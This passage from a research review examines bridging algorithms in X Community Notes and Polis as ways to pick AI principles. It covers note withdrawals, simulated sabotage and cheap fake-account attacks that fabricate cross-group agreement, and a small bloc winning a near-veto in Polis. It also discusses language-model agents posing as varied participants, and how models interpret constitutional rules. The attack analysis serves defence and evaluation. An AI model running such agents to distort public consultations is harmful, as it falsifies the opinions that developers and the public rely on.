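None of this shows that a bridging rule chooses better notes than a majority would. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after X dropped majority rule in February 2022. Ten evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and scored the later ones higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Ratings did become less partisan, in that contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups, even though the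 share of their interactions that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. The same pattern held among people who were active in both periods, so newcomers alone cannot explain it, but other changes on the platform might.

### Silence on divisive subjects

The share of notes that pass the bridging rule varies greatly by subject. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) sorted notes into subjects by keyword and calculated the average distance of each subject's notes from the centre of the left-right scale.

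| Subject | Notes published | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Covid and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The keywords for the AI group include "deepfake", so the group covers notes pointing out that a picture is fake. Its figure therefore does not show that people agree about how AI should behave.

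Poor quality may be one reason notes on divisive subjects fail to qualify, but it is not the only one. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, cites a similar finding by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that accurate notes are less likely to qualify when the content is more polarising.

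Better drafting may help more notes qualify. In Purnell's data, 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics qualified, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones. AI writers choose which posts to write notes on, so they may have picked easier cases, but some human notes probably fail because of how they are written rather than because of disagreement that no wording could overcome.

### Agreement that does not last

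X keeps collecting ratings after it displays a note, and withdraws the note if its score drops too far. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes and later withdrew 13,202 of those, or 30.2%. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to be withdrawn, as were notes on posts by accounts with many followers. Notes on science and the economy were more likely to stay up.

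Displaying a note attracts more ratings. In the four hours after a note appeared, the number of ratings jumped by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes that were later withdrawn. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to compare raters with each note's author. After display, raters who usually agreed with the author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. The raters who usually disagreed cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around display. When the team reran the scoring without these raters' later ratings, the scores of withdrawn notes rose more than those of any other notes.

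The team concludes that notes disappear mainly because of partisan or strategic rating, not poor quality. The fact that the usual opponents also turned against notes citing high-quality sources supports this. But removing mostly negative ratings will raise a note's score whatever the raters' reasons, and a bridging rule is supposed to require the approval of these same raters. Some notes also qualify because their first raters happened to be generous, and would lose that status as more ratings arrived even if nobody rated strategically. The rerun shows that a small group of opponents can decide whether a note keeps its status, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to oppose it.

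A few very active raters also have a lot of influence over which notes are displayed. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters cast about 80% of the 184 million ratings up to December 2025, and that the most active raters were the most partisan. When they reran X's code without the ten most active of the 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified. It is less clear how much of this effect comes from those raters' opinions, since deleting the same number of ratings at random would also disqualify notes that had only just qualified.

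### A second divide among raters

In 2022 the Twitter team found that a second scale, beside the one that roughly matches left and right, added little. Andreou and Sirivianos retested this on far more data by fitting the model with different numbers of scales and measuring its error in predicting ratings they had held back.

| Scales in the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
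| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second scale clearly helps predict ratings, but the third adds little. To check that the second scale did not just reflect certain subjects, they estimated raters' positions without any notes on Covid or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how the same people rated notes on those two subjects. Raters' positions on the second scale improved these predictions more than their positions on the first did.

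They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on Covid and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This is an educated guess, since they did not measure trust directly, and part of the scale may reflect region or language.

A note can qualify even if one side of a divide that the model does not represent rejects it, as in the earlier example of older and younger raters. In that simplified example, the note passes if the approving side makes up more than 60% of each political camp. If the two sides are equal in size, the note gets an intercept of only 0.3 and stays hidden, as does a note that a random half of raters found helpful.

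Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters politically. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement over the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The current rule therefore already hides most notes that split people over the second divide, but it cannot distinguish them from notes that are merely weak. Requiring agreement across both divides would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement across either one would publish notes that split people over the other.

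In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) give two reasons for keeping a single scale. A typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so extra scales may pick up noise, and one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. The test on held-back ratings largely resolves the first concern, at least for a dataset this large. The second argument is weaker because strongly polarised parties can make votes line up along one dimension even when legislators disagree about several things.

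### From notes to AI principles

Some of these findings do not apply to AI principles. Principles are not attached to posts whose spread they could slow, and researchers cannot establish that the bridging rule held back a correct principle without an outside test of correctness.

Very active raters should also have less influence in Polis. Community Notes raters choose what to rate, and Nudo and colleagues found that they return to notes about the same accounts more often than expected by chance. Polis chooses which statements to show participants, who can't search for the ones they want to defeat.

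Slow agreement is also a problem in Polis, though a less severe one, since a statement in the median conversation gets about 79 votes, while the median note in the data of Andreou and Sirivianos had 37 ratings. But a consultation has a closing date, and a statement that has not won over both sides by then is left out. Small language communities would probably suffer most. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, and 7.8% of them qualified, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that 11.7% of the Greek notes would have qualified if they had drawn as many ratings as others. An international consultation on AI could likewise lose proposals because too few people voted on them, even if no one objected.

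The 30% withdrawal rate suggests that support measured before publication can overstate support afterwards, when opponents have more reason to take part. The figure can't be used to predict the rate for principles, because it depends on raters who go looking for notes they dislike. X stops revising a note's status after two weeks, when few people are still sharing the post. A principle may guide a model for years, yet the voting normally ends before anyone sees the final list. An organiser could publish a provisional list and put it to a fresh sample of people some months later. This would also catch principles that have gone out of date. Arora and colleagues describe the same problem with notes, which nobody updates when circumstances change.

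The lack of notes on disputed matters carries over most directly to AI principles, because it results from requiring agreement across groups. A rule against helping with fraud would probably pass as easily as notes about scams do, and a rule on how to discuss immigration would probably fail. The consequences are worse for a chatbot, because X can leave a post without a note, but a model asked about immigration has to respond somehow, even if only by declining to answer.

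A bridging rule depends on the divide that its software has learned, and this may be a bigger problem for principles than for notes. Researchers needed tens of millions of ratings to establish that Community Notes was missing a second divide, whereas the Anthropic project had 38,252 votes. Nobody knows in advance what divides people most on how AI should behave. It could be party, religion, or trust in the companies that build it. Polis found two groups in that project, so its consensus score measured agreement across only one divide. A principle could have passed even if nearly all members of a small religion, spread across both groups, had rejected it.

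## Simulated attacks and identity checks

A bridging score measures agreement only if each vote is one person's honest opinion. Insincere votes, organised recruitment and false identities all undermine that assumption, and each needs a different remedy.

In strategic voting, real participants vote against their own opinion to change the result. Someone who wants a strict privacy rule at the top of a list of AI principles might reject every rival rule, including ones they like. In the earlier example, 60 of 80 people in group A and 15 of 20 in group B agreed with statement Y, which gave it a group-aware consensus of 0.54. If five of the 15 supporters in group B strategically vote against Y, the score drops to 0.37.

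Organised recruitment brings in real people who vote sincerely, but in numbers that do not reflect the public. A company might invite its customers, or a campaign its members. Turning out supporters is a normal part of politics, so the problem is mainly that readers may mistake the result for general opinion. Bridging offers some protection because doubling the size of one opinion group without changing its views leaves a statement's score almost unchanged, as long as the groups themselves stay the same.

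In a sybil attack, one actor participates under many false identities. The attacker needs no supporters and can make some accounts look like members of the opposing side.

Proof that every voter is a different person prevents only the sybil attack. Inviting people at random limits recruitment, but neither measure reveals an insincere vote.

There is little public evidence of such behaviour in real consultations. Truong and colleagues cite press reports of politically motivated down-rating on Community Notes. Gelauff excluded two of 271 Polis conversations from the analysis because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. An outsider could easily miss a careful attack, though, because the standard Polis export does not identify voters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations.

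### Raters who vote down good notes

Nobody knows the true quality of a real note for certain, so Truong and colleagues created 20,000 artificial notes of known quality and 10,750 artificial raters. They based the distribution of ratings per rater on X's data, then turned some of the raters into saboteurs.

In one version, the saboteurs reversed their verdict on every note good enough to publish and rated the others honestly. When about 12% of raters always did this, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. X's helpfulness filter, which drops raters who often disagree with the outcome, caught most of the saboteurs while there were few of them. At around 12%, there were enough of them to change the outcomes, so they no longer disagreed often enough to be dropped.

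In another version, the saboteurs attacked only good notes from one side of the viewpoint scale. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of those notes without affecting the other side's. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%. Fewer saboteurs were enough if the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint. Depending on these conditions, saboteurs had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress nine-tenths of the good notes on one side. The filter also did harm here, because most of the raters it removed were honest.

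The simulated saboteurs had an advantage over real ones because they always knew which notes were truly helpful. An attack by 12 percent of X's 1.3 million contributors would also require about 156,000 people, though a much smaller group could still do damage by concentrating on a few notes. Truong and colleagues counted a note as published if it met the basic thresholds for score and viewpoint, with the filter switched on. They did not model X's detection of accounts that rate together, its recalculation without the most active raters, or its minimum number of helpful ratings from each side.

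### Agreement from a handful of accounts

Selvam and colleagues examined the opposite danger, that a few accounts could get a poor note published. Someone who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories, so that the software treats them as people who usually disagree. If the accounts all approve the same note, the result looks like agreement across a divide. The team calls this "synthetic consensus".

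The researchers tested the idea on X's public data without using the live site. A hundred simulated accounts reached positions across the viewpoint scale from about −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to reach the publication threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

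| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is for accounts at more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. For the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. The attack mainly lifts notes that were already near the threshold, and so few ratings never lifted a clearly rejected note above it. A handful of hostile ratings could also push many published notes below the threshold.

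The analysis also found a flaw affecting honest raters, whose "not helpful" ratings can raise a note's score. If the raters' positions are fixed, the model in effect fits a line to their ratings along the viewpoint scale, and the note's score depends on the height of that line at the centre. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is near −0.5 and rated it "helpful". If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line tilts upwards towards the centre, and the model predicts more approval there even though nobody at the centre has rated the note.

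Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note at about $30. Nearly all of this pays for ten phone numbers, because X requires each contributor to verify one. The estimate covers one month of phone service, but X also requires accounts to be at least six months old.

These results concern the scoring model alone. Besides the detection of accounts that rate together, the simulation left out these safeguards:

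- a second calculation that ignores the most active 0.1% of raters
- a minimum of four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale
- a waiting period for notes that provisionally qualify
- checks based on the reasons raters give

The minimum of four ratings would hardly hinder this attack, because the accounts already cover both sides. Detecting accounts that rate together would hinder it more, especially if the attacker reuses the same accounts. The simulation also left out honest contributors who would rate the note once it appeared. A real attack would therefore cost more than $30, but the study does not establish how much more.

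X has since added a defence that the team developed. Contributors rate some notes because they come across them, and others because X asks them to. The software now uses the requested ratings to calculate a separate score, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker cannot choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the estimated cost would rise to about $3,000. That figure is a projection from the cost model, not a measurement of the defence in use.

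Polis already has some protection of this kind, because the software chooses which statement each person sees next. The protection is weak in exhaustible conversations, where most participants answer nearly every statement, so nearly every hostile account would reach the statement it targets. In open-ended conversations, only about one account in seven would vote on a particular statement during an ordinary visit.

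### Less influence for unreliable raters

Another defence gives raters unequal influence. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater to the Community Notes model, here in the notation used earlier:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

The new term, $\rho_u$, is the rater's quality sensitivity. The standard model in effect sets it to 1 for everyone. The revised model estimates it from how closely a rater's past ratings follow the notes' scores, after adjusting for the rater's leniency and viewpoint. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 has about half the usual influence on a note's score, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0 has none.

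The team fitted this model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They then replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 active raters with simulated ones. A third of these raters voted purely by viewpoint, a third voted at random, and a third always chose "helpful". TheTeam found that the simulated raters' average sensitivity fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while that of honest raters stayed at 1 or slightly above. In this test, the model distinguished careless and blindly partisan raters from honest ones.

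Organised attacks were harder to resist. The team formed 100 groups of raters with established records and had each group vote down well-rated notes from the other side of the scale. Goyal and colleagues report the average squared change in the notes' scores. The table also gives the square root of that average, which is easier to interpret because it is in standard deviations of the scores.

| Raters per group | Typical change, standard model | Typical change, new model | Reduction in squared change |
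|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 31% |

The published reductions of 8% to 39% correspond to reductions of only 4% to 22% in the typical change. Protection was weakest against the smallest groups, which would be the easiest to organise. The team acknowledges that an attacker could first earn a good reputation through honest ratings, and that a large enough group could shift the scores the model uses to assess everyone. The test ran both versions of the scoring model alone, without X's filters, so the results do not show how much protection the modification would add to the live system.

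Goyal and colleagues defend unequal influence by arguing that rating notes is a way to pool information rather than a vote. This argument does not extend to AI principles, because a person who keeps rejecting popular rules may be expressing different values, and giving that person a low weight would hide the disagreement that a bridging score is supposed to detect.

### When a bloc gains a veto in Polis

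Researchers have tested Polis against manipulation much less, but its formula shows where the main weakness lies. Suppose there are two opinion groups of 200 people, and 170 people in each agree with a statement. Its group-aware consensus is 0.72. Forty new accounts then vote on it, two in favour and 38 against. If Polis recognises the 40 as a third group, that group's estimated chance of agreement is

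$$\frac{1+2}{2+40} \approx 0.07$$

and the score falls to 0.72 × 0.07, or about 0.05. If the software instead spreads the 40 accounts evenly over the two existing groups, the score falls only to 0.60. The votes are the same in both cases, and the accounts make up just 9% of the total.

The Computational Democracy Project intends small groups to have this power, but the formula cannot distinguish a religious minority of 40 people from one person with 40 accounts.

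Such a bloc can block statements but can't promote the ones it favours, since the other groups' low support still counts against them. To promote a statement, the accounts would have to pass as members of the group that opposes it, much as in synthetic consensus. False accounts have more effect when that group is small. Suppose a statement has the support of 170 of 200 people in one group and 80 of 200 in the other. Forty false supporters in the second group would raise its score from 0.34 to 0.42. If the second group had only 20 members, eight of them in favour, the same 40 accounts would raise the score from 0.35 to 0.67.

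Whether Polis treats a bloc of accounts as a group depends on how they vote across many statements. Each account must normally cast at least seven votes to appear on the map. If the accounts vote like other people on every statement except one, they will land among the existing groups, because one statement has little effect on a map built from a hundred or more. If they vote alike on many statements and differently from everyone else, they form a tight cluster, which the software is more likely to treat as a group.

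The map keeps only two directions, so a small bloc has to compete with wider divisions among participants. By a rough calculation, 40 accounts out of 440 must differ from the rest on about three times as many statements as two equal halves would to produce the same spread on the map. Small and colleagues explain that three groups must then fit better than two in four consecutive checks, so a bloc that arrives shortly before the close may be too late. If participants already form five groups, the software can show the bloc separately only by merging or redrawing other groups.

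Accounts that always vote together therefore risk losing their influence on X, whereas in Polis they may gain a group of their own and, with it, a near-veto. A crude attack on Polis could thus do more damage than a well-disguised one.

Max-min agreement avoids this problem if the organiser defines the groups in advance, but it relies on what people say about themselves. If eight of the ten members of a small religion agree with a statement, the group's agreement rate is 80%. Ten false accounts that claim the same religion and vote against the statement would cut that rate to 40%. A statement's score is the lowest agreement rate in any group, so its score would probably be 40% too.

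### Cookies and repeat voters

By default, Polis recognises an anonymous participant by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, someone who returns on another device counts as a new participant, and one person could vote any number of times. Organisers can require people to log in with a social media account, but this only slows down people who create false accounts.

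The developers accept the risk because every obstacle reduces the number of votes, and Polis needs many votes per statement. This is reasonable for a low-stakes conversation, but the stakes are higher if a company will train a model on the result. A typical session takes about four minutes, so one person could complete sessions by hand for 40 accounts in under three hours. If those accounts joined a conversation of median size in Gelauff's records, they would make up about 11% of its participants.

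Organisers who know whom they want to hear from can send each person a single-use link, which keeps outsiders away without attaching a name to the votes. They can also connect Polis to a mailing list or to their own website's login system. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *xid*, each person's identifier then appears in the exported data. The organiser can use it to add details such as age and to check for duplicates. But if the identifier is an email address and the organiser publishes the file unedited, anyone can look up how that person voted.

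### AI agents as participants

An attacker with many accounts needs them to look like different people, and language models make this much easier. The study of the proportional veto core used simulated voters, and GPT-4o predicted people's ratings fairly accurately in the abortion trial. Both suggest that producing a plausible range of opinions takes little effort. Neither study tested whether an organiser could spot artificial participants.

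Selvam and colleagues estimate that a rating costs about five cents if a person casts it by hand, and close to zero with software. Because votes are already cheap, AI agents matter more for disguising an attack than for lowering its cost. Forty agents that disagree with one another on most statements, and unite only against a proposed limit on chatbots, would be hard to pick out. But they would also be unlikely to form an opinion group, so they would probably lose the near-veto that a group has. In the example above, they would then reduce the score to about 0.60 instead of 0.05.

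AI agents could also distort a consultation without any attacker. They can answer screening questions like those in the Anthropic project as easily as people can. A paid participant might use one just to finish sooner. If many did so, the votes would shift towards the opinions the model tends to express, and a developer could end up training a chatbot on principles that another chatbot had approved.

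No identity check prevents this, because the person who logged in is real. An organiser could ask people to vote in a supervised room, but fewer would probably take part.

### What each remedy costs

Proof-of-personhood credentials are digital tokens meant to show that the holder is a unique human being without revealing who they are.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Cost in privacy | Who may be excluded | Cost in openness |
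|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited random sample | Organised recruitment, false identities | Organiser holds contact details | People missing from the source list | Nobody can join uninvited |
| Phone login | Small sybil attacks | A number may link a person to their votes | People without a number of their own | Low |
| National identity login | Most sybil attacks | A public body may learn who took part | People without documents, foreign residents | Closed to other countries |
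| Proof-of-personhood credential | Most sybil attacks | Issuer may need documents or body scans | People who cannot or will not enrol | Depends on who can enrol |
| Anomaly detection | Crude coordination | Often needs device and timing records | Real minorities that vote alike | Published rules help attackers adapt |
| Independent audit | Undetected errors and abuse | Auditor sees detailed records | Few people | Delays the result |

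A phone check deters a prankster more than a company, because 40 numbers would cost only $120 a month at the $3 each that Selvam and colleagues assume. Stricter requirements make an attack more expensive but also keep out legitimate participants, as Selvam and colleagues acknowledge. National identity systems are much harder to cheat, but a consultation about a chatbot used in many countries has no common register to rely on. A personhood credential could solve that problem if enough people had one, though its holder could still sell it or let an AI agent vote with it.

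Anomaly detection requires a baseline for normal participation, and real consultations vary widely. In the German movement Aufstehen's Polis conversation, 26% of responses arrived in the first 24 hours. A detector that treated every surge as an attack would have flagged the movement's own supporters. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the share of one side's notes that qualify. They also point out that during an attack the algorithm is less accurate at judging which side a note belongs to, so this warning would have to rely on information from outside the system.

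Publishing code and data helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use the code and ratings that X publishes to estimate where accounts stand on the viewpoint scale, though with a 48-hour delay. All three studies of Community Notes relied on the same material. An organiser who kept everything secret would make attacks harder to plan, but would also make it harder for outsiders to find flaws.

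For AI principles, the most promising design borrows from X's latest defence. An organiser would let anyone submit statements and vote, then put the same statements to a randomly invited sample using single-use links. Only the sample's votes would determine the ranking. If a statement scored 0.05 in the open vote and 0.72 in the sample, the organiser would look for the group responsible for the gap and examine it before publishing the list. The group might be 40 false accounts, or a real community that the sample was too small to include. If it is a real community, the organiser should invite more of its members and repeat the vote on that statement.

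## Experiments and text measurements: vagueness and feeling represented

Even if every vote is a real person's honest opinion, a search for agreement across groups may favour statements that commit the developer to very little. In the earlier example, one camp wants a chatbot to refuse medical questions and the other wants it to answer them without warnings. Both might approve of "The AI should handle medical questions responsibly", because each can take "responsibly" to mean what it already wants. Lawmakers can also use vagueness to win agreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that people are more willing to pass a law with several possible meanings if one of those meanings is the one they prefer.

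People who call such statements bland may mean that they are vague, general or uncontroversial. A statement is vague if readers disagree about what it implies in particular cases. It is general if it covers many cases, and uncontroversial if nearly everyone agrees with it. "The AI should never show one user's conversation to another" is fairly clear but general, since it covers every conversation. "The AI should not help people forge banknotes" is clear, narrow and uncontroversial.

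Vagueness, unlike generality or a lack of controversy, casts doubt on whether people agree at all. If two groups approve a rule containing the word "responsibly" but mean opposite things by it, they have not agreed on how a chatbot should treat medical questions, and whoever applies the rule will decide. Agreement on an uncontroversial statement is real, though the developer may learn nothing new from it. A general rule can be both clear and demanding, but it is more likely to apply to cases that its supporters did not foresee.

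### Three principles from the Anthropic experiment

The research team assembled Anthropic's public constitution from the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, and its principles differ widely in kind. Nobody has tested how people apply them, so the following is a judgment based on their wording.

The principle "Choose the response that is most worthwhile" is general, uncontroversial and vague. It applies to any pair of answers, and nobody wants a worthless one, but someone who prefers short answers and someone who prefers thorough ones could both cite it. He et al. name this principle and "most acceptable" as examples that give no clear guidance. The list has similar principles, such as "most good qualities" and "more convenient".

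"Choose the response that is least likely to be used for scams" is also uncontroversial, but it is narrow and mostly clear. Readers might still disagree about how it applies when a company asks for a fake scam email to train its staff.

A third principle favours the response that is most "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Few would object to it, although people might disagree about whether simplified language is helpful or patronising. Anthropic's own list had no close equivalent, and the one principle the company later adopted from the experiment concerns disability rights. An uncontroversial principle can still lead a developer to change its rules.

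Some of the other principles are quite specific. One favours asking the user for clarification when a question is unclear, and another favours making clear that the answer comes from an AI. The principles selected for agreement across groups were therefore not all platitudes, but examples alone cannot show whether this way of selecting made platitudes more likely to be chosen.

### Measuring ambiguity with concrete cases

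*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that could help answer this question. The paper defines a text's ambiguity as disagreement over how it applies to concrete cases, which corresponds to vagueness as defined above.

Each rater answers two questions about a case: whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. For rater $k$ and case $j$, let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if the rater says the text permits the case and 0 otherwise, and let $q'_{jk}$ be 1 if the rater says the text prohibits it and 0 otherwise. The rater's judgment is

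$$x_{jk} = \frac{q_{jk} + (1 - q'_{jk})}{2}$$

It equals 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 if the rater thinks the text does neither. With $\bar x_j$ as the average judgment on case $j$, the ambiguity score over $m$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 4\,\bar x_j\,(1-\bar x_j)$$

The score runs from 0, when everyone gives the same clear verdict on every case, to 1.

Suppose ten people apply the rule "The AI should be respectful" to two cases. In one, a chatbot calls a user stupid, and all ten say the rule prohibits this. The average judgment is 0, so the case scores 0. In the other, the chatbot tells a user that their business plan will fail. Six people say the rule permits this, two say it prohibits it, and two say it does neither. The average judgment is 0.7, so the case scores 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. The rule's ambiguity score, averaged over both cases, is 0.42.

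Of the 0.84, 0.64 comes from differences between raters and 0.20 from the two people who found no answer in the rule. If all ten had said that the rule neither permits nor prohibits the chatbot's reply, the case would have scored 1, the maximum, even though they agreed with one another. A clear but narrow rule can therefore look very ambiguous if the cases fall outside its scope. This makes it harder to separate vagueness from a lack of generality, and the result depends heavily on the choice of cases. Dong and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only between texts that the same kinds of raters have applied to the same cases.

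Collecting so many judgments from people is expensive, so the team also built a version with raters simulated by language models. GPT-5 writes the cases and describes about 30 people with varied interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers the questions as each of those people would.

To check the simulation, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free expression, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a ban modelled on the legal test for incitement. They paired these with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults (ten Democrats, ten Republicans and ten independents) judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

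This is moderate agreement in a single subject area. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 policies. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.75. The simulation still did better than a dictionary-based measure of how concrete the words were and than asking language models to rate each policy's ambiguity directly.

Another test showed why direct ratings can mislead. The researchers created 20 statements about replacing Australia's monarchy with a republic. Half sounded vague but referred to features that both sides would recognise in the same cases. The other half sounded precise but used terms that the two sides understood differently. Language models that rated the wording alone ranked the statements in nearly the reverse order of the case-based scores. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness,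 so it does not show how often such statements occur. But it suggests that an organiser who deletes whatever sounds vague could remove some statements that both sides would apply to the same cases.

### Whether ambiguous statements win more support

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help statements win support across groups, and tested this on four Polis conversations. One was the Taiwanese consultation on Uber. The other three, on consumption, housing and energy, came from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. The team measured cross-group support by max-min agreement, excluding passes. It included only statements on which at least 20% of each opinion group had responded, then varied this cutoff to see whether the results changed.

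| Conversation | Statements at the 20% cutoff | Rank correlation between ambiguity and cross-group support |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 63 | Around zero at every cutoff |
| Consumption | 126 | Around zero at every cutoff |
| Housing | 91 | No stable relationship |
| Energy | 133 | Negative at every cutoff, from −0.14 to −0.30 for cutoffs of 10% to 40% |

None of the conversations showed a stable positive link between ambiguity and support across groups. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements tended to have less support across groups. The team treats that result as suggestive because it appears in only one dataset and is weaker in a standard correlation of the raw scores.

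The null results are weaker evidence than they look because errors in the simulated scores would shrink any real correlation. If those scores correlate with human judgments at 0.48 and the errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as only about 0.19. With the 63 statements about Uber, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance. The study could therefore have missed a moderate positive link there, though probably not a strong one. The simulated raters also judged English machine translations, and the team did not compare the simulated scores with human ratings for any of the Polis data.

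The researchers then examined statements by the Habermas Machine, which drafts common-ground statements for small groups and chooses among them by ranking. They used 1,706 ratings from discussions in which participants had started on opposite sides of questions such as whether Britain should raise the minimum wage. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only modestly, so ambiguity seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

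But these statements had already won their group's ranking, so the data would leave out any vague drafts that had failed. Something else about the statements, such as their length, could also explain the relationship.

The study is some evidence that a bridging score does not systematically reward vague wording. But it compares statements only with others in the same conversation, so the selected statements could be no vaguer than the rejected ones and still be too vague to guide a model. None of the texts were principles for AI, and the team did not test whether general or uncontroversial statements score higher, which may be the more serious concern with the Anthropic list. Researchers could ask people to apply all 275 statements from that project to the same set of chatbot conversations, and separately count how many conversations each statement covers.

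### How differently models apply the same rule

In Constitutional AI, a language model does most of the interpreting. In a study by He and colleagues, five openly available models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This is a low bar for disagreement, because if each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, at least one would do so in half of the conversations.

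Some rules did much worse. The models failed to agree unanimously in more than 85% of conversations on a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize" a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The public constitution contains a similar principle about respecting these rights. But the team had changed the rules from comparisons between two answers into requirements for a single answer. It is hard to say whether advice on a spreadsheet "clearly recognizes" a right to equality, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because the rule was irrelevant to the conversation. In training, a model must choose between two answers even when the principle is irrelevant to both, and the choice may then be arbitrary.

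The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, this guidance generally made the verdicts more consistent, but the most effective instruction varied by rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Nearly everyone shares the sentiment, but it is unclear whether an answer on an unrelated subject, such as a cake recipe, complies. The revised rule forbids only answers that "promote or condone" such things. Disagreement was measured among 12 readings of the rule, all produced by a single model, on a scale where 0 means that all readings give the same verdict and 1 means an even split. The average fell from 0.265 to 0.027 after the revision.

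Most of the seven people who compared the best revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. The new rule is nevertheless weaker, since an answer no longer has to oppose torture, only to avoid endorsing it. An organiser who rewrites principles to make them clearer may therefore also weaken them, and should put the new wording to another vote.

Even clear principles do not specify how a model should combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers. They applied each list in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked the better answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer favoured by most principles won. The two methods picked the same answer only 73%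 of the time, compared with the roughly 50% agreement expected from random guessing.

Different models applying the same principle to the same pair of answers agreed 72% of the time. When the team repeated the test with a single model, it agreed with itself 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore what one would expect from running the same model twice, but the rest suggests that models interpret some principles differently.

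Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles and rewrote borderline ones, using examples in which each had succeeded or failed. Agreement between the two ways of applying a list rose from 73% to 78%, but agreement between different models barely changed. No people judged the principles in these tests, so the figures do not measure how differently members of the public would read them. The original version of Constitutional AI picks one principle at random for each comparison, so if two principles conflict, the model receives training signals in both directions.

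Vague rules can be useful because they can cover situations that nobody foresaw, including new technologies. He et al. argue that legal systems can tolerate vague laws partly because courts review one another's interpretations and follow earlier decisions, safeguards that current AI training lacks. With a principle such as "most worthwhile", the developer's choice of model may therefore decide a question the public seemed to have answered.

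### A randomised trial of three summaries

People may feel better represented by a summary that includes their distinctive concerns than by one that contains only what everyone accepts. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised controlled trial, with a nationally representative sample, of three ways to reduce an online discussion to a small set of comments. One was Polis's method, which is based on its opinion groups, and the other two were newer algorithms.

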